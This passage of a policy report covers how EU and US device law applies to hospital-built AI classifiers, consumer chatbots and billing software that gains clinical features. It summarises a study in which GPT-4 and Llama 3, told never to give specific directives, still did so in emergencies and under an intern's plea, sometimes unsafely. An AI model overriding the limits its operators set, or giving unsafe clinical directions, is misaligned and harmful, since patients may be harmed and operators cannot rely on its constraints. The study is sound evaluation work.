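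In the summer, the FDA asked for evidence for its 2026 report, according to Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026). In response, the American Hospital Association (2026) asked for less regulation of decision support. It wants the FDA to turn its enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation into a permanent policy.

### Tools that hospitals build for themselves

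Under Article 5(5) of the MDR, a hospital in the EU can make a medical device and use it internally without a CE marking or a notified body, whatever the device's risk class. The Medical Device Coordination Group explains the conditions in its *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023).

| Condition | For a hospital's own nodule classifier |
|---|---|
| The device meets the relevant safety and performance requirements | The hospital needs evidence that the classifier works, as a company would |
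| The hospital does not transfer it to another legal entity | Ten hospitals in one legal entity can share it, but a separate hospital nearby cannot have a copy |
| The hospital has an appropriate quality management system | Written procedures cover testing, changes and corrections |
| No equivalent CE-marked device meets the patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance | The hospital searches the market first and records its reasons |
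| The hospital keeps documentation and informs the national authority on request | The file covers design, performance and intended purpose |
| The hospital publishes a declaration | It identifies the classifier and explains any requirement not fully met |
| The hospital reviews experience from use | Staff look for missed nodules and correct the cause |
| Production is not on an industrial scale | The MDR does not define this term |

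The condition on equivalent devices is probably the hardest to keep meeting. A hospital may not build a device purely to save money. If a suitable CE-marked product appears later, the hospital should start moving to it. It could keep its own classifier by showing that the commercial one performs too poorly on the hospital's reports, perhaps because its radiologists use an unusual template. To show this, it would have to compare both classifiers fairly on the same reports.

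A hospital can become a manufacturer without training a model. The group counts combining or modifying existing products as manufacturing, and it applies Article 5(5) when a hospital gives a research-only product a medical purpose. By the same logic, a hospital that writes a prompt for a general language model and routinely uses it to flag nodules has probably made a device. A doctor who uses the same prompt alone may not have made one, because the MDR generally does not regulate how individual professionals use products.

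US law has no equivalent list of conditions. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts licensed practitioners from registering as device makers if they make devices solely for their own practice, and only those who must register have to file a 510(k). It is unclear how far this exemption covers a hospital group that runs its own classifier on 10,000 reports a month. The group could also rely on the decision support exemption, on the same terms as a company.

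### How well hospitals test locally

When a hospital builds its own tool, the same people may develop and check it. University and hospital teams have published careful tests, such as the silent trial of the sepsis alert in San Diego, but teams that publish are probably not typical.

Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 65% used AI or other predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their record system. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to have made these checks. The survey covered predictive models of all kinds, so it is only a rough guide to how hospitals test text classifiers.

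A small hospital would struggle to test a classifier well by itself. Suppose it produces 1,000 radiology reports a month, of which 20 describe a nodule that needs follow-up. After three months it has 60 true cases, and two radiologists have spent 100 hours labelling reports. If the classifier flags 55 of the 60, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 82% to 96%, which is too wide to distinguish a good product from a mediocre one.

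Several hospitals could get a clearer answer by pooling their labelled reports. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to address the cost of evaluating AI devices in use, which most burdens rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients.

### Chatbots whose makers disclaim a medical purpose

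A doctor can paste 20 referral letters into a chatbot and ask which patients to see first. The doctor is then using the chatbot as a text classifier, but its supplier has typically stated that it is not for medical advice, which helps keep it outside medical device law. In practice, the doctor bears most of the responsibility.

Surveys suggest that many doctors use AI, but they don't show how many use text-classification software that has had no pre-market review. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* cites a 2026 figure of 72% of physicians using AI and says much of this use involves consumer tools, which have no CE marking as medical devices. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* cites an American Medical Association figure of 81%, up from 38% in 2023, but this includes the use of software for documentation and scheduling.

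Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep a chatbot within the US exemption. They told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to act as decision support that the FDA had not authorised, to support a professional's judgement, and never to give a specific directive, especially in an emergency. They then gave each model three requests: one about preventive care, one about an emergency such as a stroke or sepsis, and one from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do.

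The researchers ran each of five clinical scenarios five times. They then repeated the test with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from the FDA's guidance. The table shows the share of answers that fell outside the exemption.

| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with examples | Llama 3, short prompt | Llama 3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care (final answers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
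| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The instructions failed even without the plea. The percentages are imprecise because there were only five scenarios per model, and both models are now several generations old. The researchers used the FDA's 2022 guidance, but the 2026 version still treats specific directives in emergencies as a device function.

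Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to accept because their examples include Llama 3 recommending aspirin for a suspected stroke, anaphylaxis and an opioid overdose. Aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, so doctors normally scan the brain before giving it.

The study tested free-text advice rather than classification. A finished classifier can use ordinary code to reject any output except its permitted labels. A doctor using a chatbot doesn't have that safeguard, so a request to rank letters may also produce a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

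Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The closest recent work, *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), audited the mental health treatments that chatbots recommend to clinicians, caregivers and patients. The models recommended an average of 11.8 interventions per case when asked an open question, but only 1.6 for a case of ordinary stress, so they adjusted to need. They mentioned the FDA in about 20% of responses, usually to say that it had approved or cleared something. The audit did not test whether the answers fell within the decision support exemption.

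*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) gives more direct evidence of risk to patients. Physicians assessed 888 answers that four chatbots gave to primary care questions, and rated between 5% and 13% of each chatbot's answers unsafe. Newer models may do better, and a doctor may catch errors that a patient would not.

### Disclaimers and duties on model suppliers

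The FDA may consider a product a medical device despite the company's disclaimer, as a case involving a sensor rather than text shows. In July 2025 the agency sent a warning letter to Whoop, which sells a fitness wristband, about a feature that estimates blood pressure. Whoop called it a wellness feature, but the FDA considered it a medical device. In January 2026 the FDA changed its wellness policy to allow some products to estimate blood pressure solely for wellness uses.

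In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA said it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA also said that adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer does not make it less directive. That point is about the risk of products that are already devices, so it does not bring general chatbots under device law. The FDA says the paper does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers for the approaches discussed.

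Health care provider groups want AI developers to take responsibility for the safety of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That responsibility would help a hospital that buys a device built on a language model, but not a doctor who uses a chatbot whose supplier denies that it is a device.

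The FDA has suggested that model suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency about known failures in health care, results for patient subgroups and plans for notifying customers of updates. The maker of a nodule classifier that uses the model could then refer to that file in its submission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). When a doctor uses a chatbot directly, there is no device maker to refer to the file or complete the remaining tests.

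Weissman and colleagues suggest a new kind of authorisation for decision support that is not tied to a particular disease. They acknowledge that nobody knows the best way to test such a broad product. A hospital can act sooner by giving staff a tested tool for common tasks, such as ranking referrals, and banning personal chatbot accounts for those tasks.

### Billing and note-taking software that adds clinical flags

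US device law excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including billing. It also excludes electronic records equivalent to a paper chart, if the software is not intended to interpret them for diagnosis or treatment. A supplier can start with an excluded product and add features until one of them counts as a device.

Suppose a hospital buys software that reads radiology reports and assigns billing codes. The supplier then releases three updates:

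| Version | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns billing codes | Not a device | Not a device |
| Asks coders to check reports that mention a nodule but have no code for one | Not a device if the purpose is billing | Not a device if the purpose is billing |
| Shows clinicians a list of patients with nodules and no follow-up scan booked | Device | Device, unless it meets the conditions for exempt decision support |
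| Alerts the doctor on call to a report of a brain bleed | Device | Device |

The second and third versions might find almost the same reports, but the third has a medical purpose. The supplier has to recognise this, while the hospital may see only another tab in software it has used for years. Law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that a product can remain under the FDA's authority even if most of its functions are exempt.

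Note-taking software could change in the same way. The review *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* gives the example of DAX Copilot, which works inside Epic's record system, records conversations with patients and writes the clinical note. A product that drafts notes could easily start suggesting diagnoses the doctor did not mention. According to Covington, the FDA's January guidance leaves open how documentation tools should be treated. The NHS in England is clearer in its April 2025 guidance, which warns that note-taking products that use generative AI to summarise consultations are likely to be medical devices.

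Little evidence shows how often these additions affect care. In the San Diego trial of feedback to emergency doctors, a classifier built to measure quality changed the care that doctors gave or recorded, which suggests that such effects are possible. Experts checked every case in that trial, but a hospital that switches on a new feature may not arrange the same supervision.

Consumer protection law offers another remedy. In September 2024 Texas's attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies over the company's claims about how rarely its software, which summarises hospital patients' records, invents information. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about its products' accuracy. Such action can deter exaggerated claims, but it comes after hospitals have started using the software.

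A purchase contract can prevent some of these problems. It could require the supplier to tell the hospital before adding any feature that highlights individual patients, state whether the feature is a medical device, and provide the feature's accuracy study. It could also require new clinical features to stay off until the hospital has tested them on its own records without showing clinicians the results.

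### Delayed tools and unchecked tools

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay useful tools and discourage investment. The AHA says hospitals have seen decision support improve quality, safety and efficiency, and has long opposed rules that inadvertently discourage its use.

Pre-market review can delay diagnoses. In the hypothetical hospital group, the nodule classifier leads to scans for about 22 patients a month whom doctors would otherwise have lost track of. An 85-day review, like UpDoc's, would postpone about 60 of those scans and, at the rate in the Danish study, the discovery of about two cancers. A De Novo request would probably take longer. The time needed for an accuracy study is a weaker objection to review, because a careful maker would do one anyway.

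An inaccurate classifier can do more harm than a delay, because it may stay in use for years. Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals were using without FDA clearance, found only 33% of cases. If the nodule classifier also found only 33%, and doctors responded to it as in the earlier example of automation bias, they would follow up about 79% of true cases, compared with 90% without the software. About 22 more patients a month would go without follow-up. The response rates are invented and the sepsis model did not read notes, but the example illustrates how quickly the harm could exceed that of a three-month delay.

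Pre-market review would not guarantee good evidence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites an analysis which found that 24% of 903 AI devices authorised by the FDA by August 2024 had no clinical performance study. It also cites a finding that devices authorised without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. This association supports asking for better evidence as well as more reviews, although it does not prove that validation prevents recalls.

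Products based on language models can also pass outside review. Prof. Valmed, a chatbot that searches a curated database of guidelines and research to help doctors with diagnosis and treatment, obtained EU certification in class IIb in 2025. *Reaching the last mile* (2026) describes it as the first chatbot certified in that class for such decisions, but cautions that approval depends on each product and its evidence.

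The case for extending review is strongest for software whose mistakes clinicians cannot easily see, such as a classifier that determines which reports will not be read again. The US could bring more of these products under review by interpreting the exemption more narrowly, though this would cause some delay. The EU already treats them as devices but still relies on hospitals to check the tools they build themselves. In either market, a wider definition would bring few general chatbots under review if it still depended on a medical purpose, because their suppliers disclaim one.
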